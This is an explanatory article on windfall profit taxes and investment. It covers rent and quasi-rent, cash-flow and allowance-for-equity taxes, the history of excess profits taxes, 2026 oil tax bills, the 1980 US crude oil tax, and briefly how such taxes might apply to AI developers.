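# Windfall profit taxes and investment, from oil to artificial intelligence

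## What a windfall profit tax is

A windfall profit tax takes a share of the gains that companies make when circumstances favour them, for example when a war pushes up the price of oil. Governments first used such taxes widely in the First World War, when the taxes applied to business profits in general. Since 1980 the best-known examples have applied to oil and gas companies.

Supporters argue that the tax takes only money that doesn't affect companies' decisions. In *Trump says oil companies are ‘making too much money’*, the economist Besedeš (2026) wrote of that year's price rise that companies were going to pump the oil anyway and the war only made each barrel worth more. Opponents reply that companies drill partly in the hope of unusually profitable years, and that taxing those years removes this incentive. In NPR's *Oil companies are making billions*, Dustin Meyer of the American Petroleum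 Institute, the US industry's trade association, argued that windfall tax proposals erode the certainty that investment needs. Besedeš noted that neither side has put a dollar figure on the investment that a tax would deter.

### Windfalls, rents and marginal investments

Suppose a company can develop an oil field for $100 million. The field will yield 2 million barrels at a running cost of $10 each, all sold a year later at an expected price of $70. Sales would bring in $140 million and running costs would be $20 million, leaving $120 million. Investors who could earn 10 per cent elsewhere at similar risk would want $110 million back on the $100 million spent. That 10 per cent is the normal return, the lowest return at which investors will fund a project of a given risk. The other $10 million is economic rent, which is any return above the normal one. A government could tax away all of this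 rent and the field would still be barely worth developing.

Now a war lifts the price to $100 after the company has spent its money, and the field brings in $60 million more than planned. This is a windfall, a gain from an unexpected change in circumstances rather than from new effort or spending. Windfalls and rent overlap but are different. If development had run over budget and cost $200 million, the company would have received the same $60 million windfall and still made a loss. A company with an unusually cheap deposit can earn rent every year without any surprise. In *Excess Profit Taxes*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022) treat windfalls as only one possible part of the profit above the normal return, alongside rents from market power or a good location. Baunsgaard and Vernon (2022) point out in *Taxing Windfall Profits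 in the Energy Sector* that the size of a windfall depends on the price each investor had expected. No tax authority can observe that expectation, so windfalls are hard to measure.

In the original example, with oil at $70, a company that has already spent the $100 million will keep pumping as long as the price covers the $10 running cost. It would therefore keep pumping even if a tax took nearly all of the $120 million left after running costs. Yet only $10 million of that is rent. The rest is quasi-rent, a return that looks like rent once the money is spent but that investors needed to expect before they spent it. If a government took the quasi-rent, it would still get the oil from this field, but few companies would offer to develop the next one.

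The next field might be identical except that it costs $109 million to develop. Its investors would want $119.9 million back and would expect $120 million. It is a marginal investment, meaning that it is only just worth making and so is the first to be dropped when a tax lowers its return. A charge of $1 a barrel, $2 million in all, would stop it, while the cheaper field would still go ahead with $8 million of rent left. An industry's average profit is therefore a poor guide to how a tax will affect its investment, which depends on how many projects are marginal and how the tax treats them.

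Besedeš cites estimates by Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, that the 49 largest oil and gas companies will collect about $272 billion of windfall in 2026, roughly 70 per cent of their combined annual investment budgets, while their investment has barely moved. He concludes that the investment case against a windfall tax is weakening. The figures suggest that taxing this windfall now would cancel few projects immediately. They are much weaker evidence on the industry's argument, which is about marginal fields, whose investors may be counting on a share of the next price rise.

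### Output or profit, past or future

The charge of $1 a barrel is a production-based tax, which is a tax on output or revenue that is due whatever the costs. Royalties and excises are other examples. A profit-based tax is charged on revenue minus costs. If the government instead took half of everything above the normal return, the $109 million field would owe $50,000 on its $100,000 of rent and would go ahead.

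Baunsgaard and Vernon rank taxes on this basis. A tax on rent alone leaves investment unchanged. An ordinary corporate income tax can reduce investment, because it also falls on the normal return to shareholders' money. Royalties and other taxes on production reduce it more, because they are charged regardless of costs. In Besedeš's view, the closest working examples of a pure rent tax are the special petroleum taxes of Norway and Australia, under which companies first deduct all their costs and a normal return. The US Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Windfall Profits Taxes* (2022) similarly distinguishes between excise and income forms of the tax. It adds that a temporary excise is unlikely to affect long-term drilling much, though it may lead producers to pause or postpone output until the tax ends.

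The effect of a windfall tax also depends on whether it applies to past or future gains. A tax on profits from oil already sold cannot change how much of that oil companies produced, while a tax on future gains changes the return on oil still underground and on undeveloped fields. But taxing past gains can also affect future investment, because investors may expect the government to do it again. Baunsgaard and Vernon warn that temporary windfall taxes tend to raise the risk investors see, and they recommend a permanent tax on rent that companies can take into account before they invest.

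The name of a tax is a poor guide to what it taxes. The US "windfall profit tax" of 1980 was an excise on each barrel of oil. While Congress was still debating it, the Washington Post observed that it had "nothing to do, in fact, with profits", a remark quoted in Tax Notes' *The Windfall Profit Tax* (2005). In 2022 members of Congress proposed a Big Oil Windfall Profits Tax Act, which was also a charge per barrel, and a Stop Gas Price Gouging Tax and Rebate Act, which was legally an excise but in effect a tax on profit. The second would have taken half of large oil companies' taxable income above 110 per cent of its 2015–2019 level. The European Union's levy of the same year was called a "solidarity contribution", but it was closer to a tax on windfall profits than most taxes called windfall profit taxes.

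### From wartime profits to the oil price rise of 2026

Twenty-two countries adopted some kind of excess profits tax in the early part of the First World War, according to research that Hebous and colleagues cite. Denmark was among the first, in 1915. Danes called the levy the "Gulasch tax", after the exporters who sold food to Germany, and its rates ran from 8 to 20 per cent. By 1918 Britain taxed profit above a "pre-war standard" at 80 per cent. A company could set that standard at its average profit in two of the last three years before the war, or at a fixed percentage of its capital, whichever was larger.

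These two yardsticks match the two ideas in the oil-field example. Comparing profit with pre-war profit identifies the windfall, the part that the war brought. Comparing it with a percentage of capital identifies something nearer to economic rent, whatever its origin. The United States calculated the tax both ways under its act of 1918 and collected the higher amount. Hebous and colleagues judge that the need for revenue was the main motive for these taxes, although governments spoke of wiping out war profits. The British tax brought in 32 per cent of all government revenue in 1918. People have complained about the effect on investment since the taxes began. A critic of the American version, whom the Tax Foundation quotes, called it "a penalty on brains, energy, and enterprise" that discouraged new ventures and protected old monopolies. The complaint has some logic, since a young company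 has neither a record of past profits nor much capital to justify a high level of untaxed profit.

The US Congress returned to the idea in the Second World War, passing four excess profits statutes between 1940 and 1943, according to the encyclopedia entry *Excess Profits Tax*. The top rate rose from 50 to 95 per cent, with a tenth of the tax refundable after the war. Companies could exempt either 95 per cent of their average earnings from 1936 to 1939 or a return of 5 to 8 per cent on their capital. The tax ended on 1 January 1946 and came back for the Korean War, from July 1950 to the end of 1953. President Truman backed it as a way to pay for defence in a letter published by the Truman Library (1950). Companies could again choose how to calculate their exemption, using either a return on capital or their average income in three of the four years from 1946 to 1949, according to the official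 explanation of the *Excess Profits Tax Act, 1950*.

The US Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of 1980 broke with this pattern because it was charged per barrel and applied to a single industry. The next large wave of windfall taxes followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Britain introduced its Energy Profits Levy that May, and the EU adopted the solidarity contribution in October. The contribution applied to fossil fuel companies' taxable profits in 2022, 2023 or both, and took at least 33 per cent of the portion more than 20 per cent above the 2018–2021 average. For 2022, it was therefore largely a tax on past gains. The baseline included 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for oil, so some of the "surplus" was recovery rather than windfall. By mid-2024, member states had collected €26.15 billion from the contribution and its national equivalents, according to the European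 Commission's *Report on Chapter III of Council Regulation (EU) No 2022/1854* (2025).

In 2026, war between the United States, Israel and Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose to nearly $120 a barrel in late April. Proposals for windfall taxes appeared in Brazil, the EU, the United States and Australia. Wood Mackenzie's *Oil above US$100/bbl revives windfall tax debate across four continents* (2026) notes that prices have often peaked by the time such a tax becomes law. It also finds that governments with flat tax rates are the most likely to turn to new levies, while those whose share of revenue rises automatically with the price rarely need to. In October, the European Commission was setting up a working group on a new levy while ExxonMobil's legal challenge to the 2022 levy remained unresolved, according to Offshore Engineer's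 *EU Weighs New Tax on Oil and Gas Windfall Profits* (2026). Euronews' *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (2026) describes a legal study, published in November, which suggested that the EU could avoid the unanimous consent its taxes require by designing the levy around climate or energy aims instead of revenue.

Two of the American bills would tax the price rise directly. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Ro Khanna introduced the first in March 2026, and Representative Brad Sherman introduced the second in May. The terms below come from the U.S. Senate's *Big Oil Windfall Profits Tax Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Iran War Oil Crisis Windfall Profits Tax Act* (2026).

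| | Whitehouse–Khanna | Sherman |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 50% of the price above the threshold | 100% of the price above the threshold |
| Threshold | Average Brent price in 2025, about $69 | $75 for West Texas Intermediate, the US benchmark |
| Companies covered | Over 300,000 barrels a day, output and imports together | Over 100,000 barrels a day, output and imports together |
| Start | Oil extracted or imported after 31 December 2025 | Oil extracted or imported after enactment |
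| End | None | When hostilities are over, the Strait of Hormuz is open and the price is below $75 |
| Tax per barrel at $100 | $15.50 | $25 |

Whitehouse told NPR that his bill would let the companies "keep half of the excess profits", but it would actually let them keep half of a price difference. Neither bill bases the tax on costs or profits, so a company with expensive wells would owe as much per barrel as one with cheap wells. At a price of $100, a covered company would keep $84.50 a barrel under Whitehouse and Khanna's bill and $75 under Sherman's. Oil that costs $80 a barrel to extract would therefore still be worth pumping under Whitehouse and Khanna's bill but not under Sherman's, and oil that costs $90 would not be worth pumping under either.

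Exemptions would limit the damage to output. Companies below the first bill's threshold account for roughly 70 per cent of US production, according to Whitehouse's summary of the *Big Oil Windfall Profits Tax Act* (2026), which also estimates revenue at about $33 billion a year with oil at $100. Both bills would return the money to households as rebates. The first would apply retroactively from January, so part of it would fall on past gains that companies can no longer undo, but it would then continue indefinitely as a tax on future output. Sherman's bill would not be retroactive, and its end depends on a war. Whitehouse expects "an uphill struggle" to pass his bill.

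### Why the question arises for artificial intelligence

The Congressional Research Service noted in 2022 that some technology companies may also have made windfalls during the pandemic. In artificial intelligence, some people are also interested in taxes as a way to slow development. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable AI models of their time, which requires vast investment in compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run models. Those who want to slow this work fear that the models' abilities are growing faster than anyone's means of controlling them, and a tax is a familiar tool that acts on a whole industry's spending. They want a tax that reduces investment, whereas a finance ministry usually wants one that leaves it alone. A well-designed tax on AI profits would raise money and barely change the pace of development if those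 profits are mostly rent, but it could slow development if they are mostly quasi-rent. A compute tax would work more like the charge on each barrel of oil, because it would be due on buying or using compute whether or not the user made a profit.

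## When a tax on profit leaves investment unchanged

A government can tax economic rent without measuring it, for example through a cash-flow tax on profit. Under this tax, companies deduct the full cost of an investment in the year they make it, which economists call expensing, and the government refunds the tax value of any loss. The economist E. Cary Brown showed in 1948 that such a tax need not change any investment decision. In 1978, *The structure and reform of direct taxation* turned Brown's idea into a practical proposal. It was the work of a committee led by the economist James Meade, which the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, had asked to study the whole UK tax system.

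### One project under different taxes

Suppose a company can spend $100 million now and receive $115 million in a year, and its investors require a return of 10 per cent. They would accept $110 million, so the other $5 million is rent. To compare sums at different dates, investors convert them into today's money. At 10 per cent, $115 million in a year is worth 115 ÷ 1.1, or about $104.5 million, today. Subtracting the $100 million cost leaves a net present value of $4.5 million. A company gains from projects with a positive net present value and loses from those with a negative one.

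Under a 50 per cent cash-flow tax, the company deducts the $100 million at once, which cuts the tax on its other profits by $50 million, so it bears only half the cost. A year later it keeps half of the $115 million, and this $57.5 million is worth $52.3 million today. The net present value is $2.3 million, half of what it was without the tax.

If an investment costs C and earns R a year later, and the required return is r, its net present value without tax is R/(1 + r) − C. A cash-flow tax at rate t reduces the cost to (1 − t)C and the income to (1 − t)R, so it multiplies the net present value by (1 − t). At any rate below 100 per cent, this cannot turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. Ruf (2012) defines a tax as neutral if it leaves the sign of the net present value unchanged, as this one does.

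*The Cash Flow Corporate Income Tax* (King, 1987) describes the government as a sleeping partner that pays a share of the cost, takes the same share of the proceeds and has no say in decisions. *Taxing Corporate Income* (Auerbach, Devereux and Simpson, 2008) notes that in an economy closed to foreign trade and capital, the tax rate could in principle be 99 per cent without distorting investment, though managers might work less hard or divert company money.

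Most company taxes work differently. The table compares the cash-flow tax with a tax that lets the company deduct its cost only when the income arrives, and with a small tax on sales.

| Tax ($ million) | Company pays now | Company keeps in a year | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 115 | +4.5 |
| 50% cash-flow tax | 50 | 57.5 | +2.3 |
| 50% tax on profit, cost deducted a year later | 100 | 107.5 | −2.3 |
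| 5% tax on sales | 100 | 109.25 | −0.7 |

With the delayed deduction, the company pays $7.5 million, half of its $15 million accounting profit. That is more than the $5 million of rent, because the tax also falls on the $10 million normal return. The sales tax costs $5.75 million, also more than the rent. The cash-flow tax collects $57.5 million, but the government has already contributed $50 million, which would have grown to $55 million at 10 per cent, so its net take is $2.5 million, or half the rent. A 50 per cent tax can therefore discourage investment less than a 5 per cent tax on a different base.

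### The user cost of capital

The cost of a delayed deduction depends on how long the company waits. Let z be the present value of the deductions that a company receives for each dollar it spends. Under expensing z is 1. If the deduction comes a year later, z is 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91. After tax relief, each dollar of investment costs the company 1 − tz, and it keeps 1 − t of each dollar of income. To break even, a dollar of investment must therefore bring in pre-tax income with a present value of

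(1 − tz)/(1 − t)

This is the tax term in the user cost of capital, the yearly cost of owning an asset. Under expensing it is (1 − t)/(1 − t), which equals 1 at any tax rate. In the example with the delayed deduction it is 1.09, so a $100 million project needs income of $120 million in a year. The tax has raised the required return from 10 to 20 per cent, which is more than the 15 per cent the project would earn. At a 75 per cent tax rate, the required return would be 40 per cent. For assets that last many years, King multiplies the same term by the yearly cost of financing the asset and replacing what wears out.

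Ordinary tax systems are often closer to neutral than this example. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) describes an American company that buys $1 million of computers when the tax rate is 35 per cent. Deducting the full cost immediately would save the company $350,000 in tax. Under the normal rules, it spreads the deductions over six tax years, and the tax savings are worth $311,000 at a 7 per cent discount rate. That makes z about 0.89 and the tax term 1.06. If the company can deduct half the cost immediately and the rest on the normal schedule, the tax term falls to 1.03.

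The term can also fall below 1. An investment allowance, which lets a company deduct more than the actual cost, can raise z above 1, as in the UK's 2022 levy. If z is 1.2 and the tax rate is 50 per cent, the term is 0.8, and the company can profit from projects that would lose money without the tax. A higher tax rate then encourages investment, because each deduction saves more.

### The allowance for corporate equity

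Other deduction schedules can also make z equal 1. A business tax is neutral if the deductions for an investment have the same present value as its cost, a general rule that Boadway, Sato and Tremblay (2016), in *Cash-Flow Business Taxation Revisited*, attribute to Boadway and Bruce (1984). The company can spread its deductions over any period, provided it earns interest on whatever it has yet to deduct. For example, it could deduct $60 million now and the other $40 million in a year, with 10 per cent interest. The later deduction of $44 million is worth $40 million today, so the total present value is again $100 million.

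When a company borrows to invest, an ordinary corporate tax already falls only on rent, the profit left after paying for finance. Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 10 per cent and earns $15 million after deducting the cost of the investment. It also deducts $10 million of interest and pays tax on the remaining $5 million. If shareholders supply the money, the company has no interest to deduct and pays tax on the full $15 million. The tax therefore discourages investment with shareholders' money and encourages companies to borrow.

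An allowance for corporate equity removes the difference by letting companies deduct a notional return on shareholders' money. An IFS group proposed it in 1991, and IFS's *Taxing corporate income* explains how it works. In the example, the company spends the full $100 million now and deducts $110 million a year later. At a 50 per cent rate, it pays $2.5 million in tax and keeps $112.5 million. The net present value is $2.3 million, the same as under the cash-flow tax. Because the government gives the relief later, it has less need to pay refunds to companies that have just invested. Brazil, Italy, Croatia and Belgium have used versions of the allowance.

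The IFS chapter argues that the notional return should equal the interest rate on safe government bonds, even though investors require a higher return from risky projects than from safe ones. The allowance replaces a tax deduction that the company would otherwise receive immediately, and a deduction that the company is certain to use later is as safe as a bond. For example, if the bond rate is 3 per cent, a permanent allowance of £30 a year is worth the same as an immediate deduction of £1,000.

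This argument holds only if the company is certain to use the relief. With a 3 per cent allowance, the company in the $100 million example would deduct $103 million in a year and save $51.5 million in tax. Discounted at 3 per cent, that saving is worth $50 million today, and the project keeps its value of +$2.3 million. If the company doubts that it will have enough profit to use the deduction, it may discount the saving at 10 per cent, like its other income. The saving is then worth $46.8 million, and the project's value falls to −$0.9 million.

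### Companies without profits or cash

A company needs taxable profits, or a refund from the government, to benefit from a deduction. Loss offset is the extent to which a company's losses reduce its tax, and a neutral tax requires full loss offset. A new company with no other income may have to carry its $100 million deduction forward to the following year. If the deduction earns no interest, the company is in the same position as under the delayed-deduction tax, and its project is worth −$2.3 million. The same project could be worth +$2.3 million to an established rival with profits elsewhere. Auerbach (1983) found that the lack of refunds in the US corporate tax gave companies different incentives to invest depending on their past earnings.

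Governments can fix this problem by refunding losses, as Norway does for offshore petroleum, or by adding interest to them. UK oil companies can increase unused deductions by 10 per cent a year for up to ten accounting periods, according to *Examining the Effect of the UK Oil and Gas Windfall Tax* (Abdul-Salam, 2022). In the $100 million example, a 10 per cent increase would restore neutrality for a company that expected to earn a profit the following year, but it would not help a company that never earned one. King suggested letting companies sell their tax losses to others. Companies were already doing something similar through leasing, in which a profitable company buys equipment, claims the deduction and rents the equipment to a company that could not have used the deduction.

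A cash-flow tax does not limit how much a debt-free company can reinvest, even if the company cannot borrow, provided the deduction reduces its tax bill immediately. Suppose such a company has $120 million of revenue after running costs. If it reinvests the whole amount, its deduction equals that revenue and it owes no tax.

A company with old debts may invest less under the version of the tax that Meade's committee called the R base, because interest is not deductible. If the company earns $120 million and owes $20 million of interest, it could invest $100 million without the tax. With a 50 per cent tax it can invest only $80 million, because it must also pay $20 million in tax. It can afford fewer projects, even though they are as good as before. King warned that the loss of interest deductions could cause acute distress to heavily indebted companies, and suggested phasing the deductions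 out over five to ten years.

Zwick and Mahon found that, in practice, companies' investment depends heavily on cash. They used tax records for more than 120,000 American companies to study "bonus depreciation", which let companies deduct more of the cost of equipment in the first year. They compared industries that buy long-lived equipment, and so gained most from the policy, with industries that buy short-lived equipment. The policy raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to other investment, by 10.4 per cent in 2001–2004 and 16.9 per cent in 2008–2010. Small companies responded 95 per cent more than large ones. Companies responded only when the deduction cut their tax bill immediately, even though those without taxable profits could carry it forward to later years.

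Present values alone would not predict such a strong response. In the computer example, immediately deducting half the cost increases the present value of the tax savings by only $20,000, or 2 per cent of the purchase price, but it increases the first year's saving by $140,000. Companies that were short of cash, or whose managers cared most about this year's tax bill, would have noticed the larger figure. Zwick and Mahon also found that companies with little cash, and those that paid no dividends, responded 1.5 to 2.6 times as strongly as others. The study compares industries with one another, so it does not measure the policy's effect on total investment. But it suggests that a tax with delayed deductions can deter small or cash-poor companies more than the user-cost formula implies.

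A cash-flow tax can also increase investment when there are problems in lending. Boadway and colleagues model banks that must spend money to check whether a failed company is really insolvent. If the banks can deduct these costs, the tax increases investment in the model without increasing the risk of bankruptcy.

### When the tax rate changes

A tax on cash flow leaves investment unchanged only if the government pays the same share of the cost as it later takes of the income. The tax rate must therefore stay constant, as Sandmo (1979) showed in *A note on the neutrality of the cash flow corporation tax*. Howitt and Sinn (1989), in *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation*, found that a tax on companies' real cash flow affects investment if and only if the rate changes.

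If the company deducts its $100 million when the tax rate is 25 per cent and earns its $115 million after the rate has risen to 50 per cent, it bears $75 million of the cost but keeps only $57.5 million of the income. The net present value is then −$22.7 million, and the project would have to return 65 per cent to break even. Even a rise from 25 to 26 per cent in the year between spending and earning lifts the required return from 10 to about 11.5 per cent.

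Bradford (1998) points out in *Transition to and Tax-Rate Flexibility in a Cash-Flow-Type Tax* that introducing a tax has the same effect as raising an existing one from zero. He gives the example of a shopkeeper who buys $10,000 of tomato juice the day before a 20 per cent cash-flow tax begins. The shopkeeper sells it for about $10,000 the day after and keeps only $8,000, because the purchase came too early to deduct. King calls this effect on earlier investments a capital levy. If companies expect the tax, they will hold back investment.

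A falling rate has the opposite effect. If the company deducts the cost at 50 per cent and pays tax on the income at 25 per cent, it bears $50 million of the cost and keeps $86.25 million of the income. The net present value rises to $28.4 million. At these rates, the company would break even on a $100 million project that returned only $73.3 million.

A temporary high rate with expensing can therefore speed up investment. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent this year and 25 per cent from next year. Investing now is worth $28.4 million to the company, while waiting until next year is worth only $3.1 million in today's money. The company has a strong reason to invest this year, as long as it has enough profit this year to use the deduction and will earn the income after the rate has fallen. It may still pay more tax overall, because the high rate also applies to profits from its older projects.

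In *Petroleum Profit Tax Would Be Efficient and Progressive*, Matheson reaches the opposite conclusion about a temporary US surtax on oil profits. She notes that oil companies would deduct their investment at the standard 21 per cent rate but sometimes pay a much higher rate on their income, which discourages investment. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different timing. A surtax introduced when prices rise taxes income from wells that companies drilled when the rate was low. If companies can expense investment at the high rate, the government also bears a larger share of the cost of fields that will start producing after the surtax ends. The effect on a project depends on when the company spends the money, when the oil flows and how long the surtax lasts.

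Announcing a change in advance can disrupt investment even if the new rules are better. King warned that if the government announced a new cash-flow tax without backdating it, investment would collapse until the tax began, because companies would wait for the more generous deductions. According to Zwick and Mahon, American legislators made bonus depreciation retroactive for this reason.

Bradford suggests two ways to protect investment from rate changes. The government could keep taxing income from an investment at the rate at which the company deducted the cost. Or it could replace expensing with yearly deductions for the asset's loss of value, plus interest on the part not yet deducted. Under the second method, in the case where the rate rises from 25 to 50 per cent, the company would deduct $110 million when the income arrived, and the 50 per cent rate would apply to both. The project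 would then be worth +$2.3 million instead of −$22.7 million. The drawback of both methods is that the tax authority must measure accurately how fast assets lose value, which it would not need to do with a constant rate and interest on unused deductions.

If a cash-flow tax does not deter investment, King observes, a government may also be tempted to promise a constant rate and then raise it once companies have invested. But if companies expect this, the tax does deter investment. The UK had a system close to a cash-flow tax from 1973 to 1984, and neither of the two main parties tried to raise the rate while in power. King suggests that concern for their reputations may have restrained them.

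### Other uses for the same people and money

The $100 million cost in the example leaves out anything else the company gives up, such as other projects it could have done if it has only one team able to do the work. Suppose the best alternative has a net present value of $3 million. If the same 50 per cent cash-flow tax applies to both projects, the original's value falls to $2.3 million and the alternative's to $1.5 million, so the company still chooses the original. If the alternative is in an untaxed industry or country, it is still worth $3 million, and the company chooses it instead. The company would switch at any tax rate above 34 per cent, even though the original project would still be profitable.

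Devereux and Griffith analysed decisions of this kind in *The taxation of discrete investment choices* (1998), where a company must choose one of several projects that all earn at least the required return. These decisions include choices of technology as well as location. The difficulty would disappear if the company could hire a second team and raise enough money to do both projects. It matters most when the company cannot easily buy more of the scarce resource.

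Unpaid effort causes a related problem, because companies can deduct only what they spend. Suppose $20 million of the $100 million cost is work that the founders do without pay, in the hope of a reward later. The company can deduct only $80 million, and under a 50 per cent tax the project is worth −$7.7 million. The tax authority would see a very high return on the money spent, but part of that return is quasi-rent. The IFS chapter notes that such apparent rents can be returns on past effort as well as past spending.

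### Average and marginal tax rates

A company choosing between countries faces the same problem as the company with one team, because it usually wants only one new factory. It therefore compares average tax rates, the share of the project's total gain that it would lose to tax in each country. The marginal tax rate measures how much a tax raises the return required from a project that is only just worth doing. A cash-flow tax does not raise that return, so its marginal rate is zero, but it can still take half of the rent from a very profitable project.

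In *The impact of the global minimum tax on incentives for business location*, Bares, Devereux and colleagues (2026) describe how a company chooses between two countries. If a project is worth x in one country and y in the other before tax, the company compares x(1 − a) with y(1 − b), where a and b are the two average tax rates. With values of $4.5 million and $3 million and average rates of 50 per cent and zero, the company chooses the less valuable project because it keeps $3 million after tax instead of $2.25 million, but the world as a whole loses $1.5 million.

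The average rate depends on how profitable the project is. In *Evaluating tax policy for location decisions* (2003), Devereux and Griffith calculate it as a weighted average of the marginal rate and an adjusted version of the official rate, with the weights set by profitability. Their measure divides the tax by the project's whole return, including the normal return, so the 50 per cent cash-flow tax, which takes $2.5 million of the example's $15 million return, has an average rate of about 17 per cent. If the project brought in $210 million instead of $115 million, the average rate would be about 45 per cent. The more profitable a project is, the more its investors would gain by going elsewhere, and those with barely profitable projects could almost ignore the tax.

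Auerbach and colleagues divide a company's entry into a foreign market into four decisions. The average tax rate influences whether the company produces abroad and which country it chooses. The marginal rate then influences how much it invests there. The official rate influences where it reports its profits, since companies can shift profits on paper, for example through loans between their own subsidiaries. A cash-flow tax is neutral only for the decision about how much to invest.

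The evidence supports this distinction. Auerbach and colleagues cite research showing that average tax rates, not marginal ones, affected where in Europe American multinationals located. They add that studies typically find that tax has a much larger effect on how investment is distributed among countries than on how much is invested within one country. Much of the investment that a national tax deters may therefore move abroad.

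If many countries act together, companies have fewer places to move to, but investment can still fall. More than 140 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. Bares and colleagues estimate that it would reduce these companies' investment by between 3.2 and 11.2 per cent. Companies had been lowering the effective tax on their investments by shifting profits to tax havens, and the minimum tax makes this less worthwhile. At the 15 per cent rate, it also distorts companies' choice of location slightly more, because companies in high-tax countries had been using havens the most.

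A country acting alone can tax some kinds of rent more heavily than others. An oil company cannot move a deposit that is cheap to extract to another country, so it will accept a high tax as long as it has enough people and money to develop both the deposit and its projects elsewhere. A company whose rent comes from a design or an unusually skilled team can earn that rent in many countries. Auerbach and colleagues conclude that competition between countries would almost certainly rule out the very high cash-flow tax rates possible in a closed economy.

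## The US Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of 1980

From March 1980 until August 1988, American oil producers faced a tax of up to 70 per cent on part of the price of each barrel. It was largely a tax on production, and its effects are hard to isolate because the government introduced it while removing price controls that had held output down, and because the price of oil collapsed in 1986, halfway through the tax's planned life.

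### The bargain over price controls

President Nixon froze wages and prices in August 1971, and the government kept its controls on oil prices after the general freeze ended in 1973. By 1979 companies could charge only $5.86 a barrel for oil from properties that began producing before 1973, and $13.06 for most newer oil, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* (2006). These two categories made up about 70 per cent of US output. The rest, which included oil from Alaska's North Slope and from the smallest wells, sold for about $18.50.

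A 1975 law allowed the president to start lifting the controls in June 1979, and any that remained would expire at the end of September 1981. In April 1979, President Carter announced that he would use this power and proposed a tax on the resulting gains. Congress generally opposed decontrol, and many people doubted that it would accept higher prices without the tax. Its Joint Committee on Taxation had estimated that decontrol would raise the industry's revenue by about $1 trillion between 1980 and 1990. Carter signed the tax into law on 2 April 1980. President Reagan removed the last controls on 28 January 1981, eight months early.

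The House Ways and Means Committee, which handles tax bills, argued that for most types of oil, raising prices beyond a certain point would add little production. Companies had drilled their existing wells expecting much lower prices, so the committee regarded most of the price increase as a windfall. It also complained that some producers were spending their extra revenue on unrelated businesses. It accepted that a high price might be necessary to attract investment in new oil. Congress therefore taxed oil from old wells most heavily.

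### How the tax worked

The tax applied to the gap between a barrel's selling price and a base price that rose with inflation. The law sorted oil into three tiers, each with its own rate and base price. The last two columns below are for a barrel sold at $32.37, the average world price in 1980, and leave out a small deduction for state taxes.

| Type of oil | Rate for large companies | Average base price, 1980 | Tax per barrel | Producer keeps |
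|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier I: most oil from reservoirs in production before 1979 | 70% | $12.81 | $13.69 | $18.68 |
| Tier II: oil from "stripper" wells, which yield 10 barrels a day or less, and from naval reserves | 60% | $15.20 | $10.30 | $22.07 |
| Tier III: newly discovered oil, heavy oil and extra oil from advanced recovery methods | 30% | $16.55 | $4.75 | $27.62 |

The tax on a Tier I barrel was 70 per cent of the $19.56 gap between the $32.37 selling price and the $12.81 base price. This came to $13.69, or 42 per cent of the selling price. The tax also took 70 cents of each further dollar, so changes in the price had little effect on what a producer of old oil kept.

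Independent producers, those without large refining or retail businesses, paid 50 per cent on Tier I oil and 30 per cent on Tier II. These lower rates covered only their first 1,000 barrels a day, as Levy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, explained in 1981. A tax act that year exempted the independents' stripper wells and scheduled gradual cuts in the rate on newly discovered oil. The rate fell to 22.5 per cent in 1984. The base price for Tier III rose 2 percentage points a year faster than inflation. About a third of US oil was exempt, including oil owned by state governments and charities, and new oil from much of Alaska.

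The Tier I example describes a barrel already free of price controls, but most old oil in 1980 was still controlled. From that January, the government let another 4.6 per cent of it sell at the market price each month, so a little over half was free by December. The tax reached its full effect only in 1981, after Reagan's decision.

A "net income limitation" reduced the tax on oil that was expensive to produce. The taxable windfall on a barrel could not exceed 90 per cent of the net income from it, according to Chung's *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, 1984*, an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) bulletin. If a Tier I barrel cost $25 to produce, it would earn $7.37 before the tax. The limit would cut the taxable windfall from $19.56 to $6.63 and the tax from $13.69 to $4.64, so the company would make $2.73 on the barrel instead of losing $6.32. For oil like this, the tax worked more like a tax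 on profit. In the last quarter of 1984, the limit reduced the industry's tax bill by $249 million, or 11 per cent.

Producers could also deduct the windfall tax from their taxable income. At the corporate tax rate of 46 per cent, a windfall tax of $13.69 saved a company $6.30 in income tax, so the Treasury gained only $7.39. The deduction greatly reduced the revenue from the windfall tax but had much less effect on incentives. After income tax, the windfall tax lowered what a company kept from $17.48 (54 per cent of $32.37) to $10.09 (54 per cent of $18.68). This was a fall of 42 per cent, the same as before income tax.

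### Compared with controls, or with free prices

A producer who kept $18.68 received 42 per cent less than the uncontrolled price, but 43 per cent more than the controlled price of $13.06 and more than three times the $5.86 that the oldest wells received. The tax on its own weakened the incentive to pump and drill, but decontrol and the tax together gave nearly every producer a stronger incentive than controls had.

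Levy quantified both comparisons. She started with a Congressional Budget Office forecast of output under continued controls, then calculated how much more companies would produce at higher prices. This calculation required the supply elasticity, the percentage change in output that follows a one per cent change in the price producers keep. She assumed 0.2 for existing properties and tried three values for newly discovered oil.

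| Elasticity for new oil | Output in 1985 under controls (million barrels) | Decontrol with the tax | Decontrol without the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,748 | 3,259 | 3,628 |
| 0.5 | 2,748 | 3,635 | 4,192 |
| 0.8 | 2,748 | 4,188 | 5,091 |

In the first row, which Levy thought most likely, output with the tax is 10 per cent lower than with free prices and 19 per cent higher than under price controls. Both effects are probably too large, because she assumed that oil would sell for about $54 a barrel by 1985, about twice its actual price at the start of that year.

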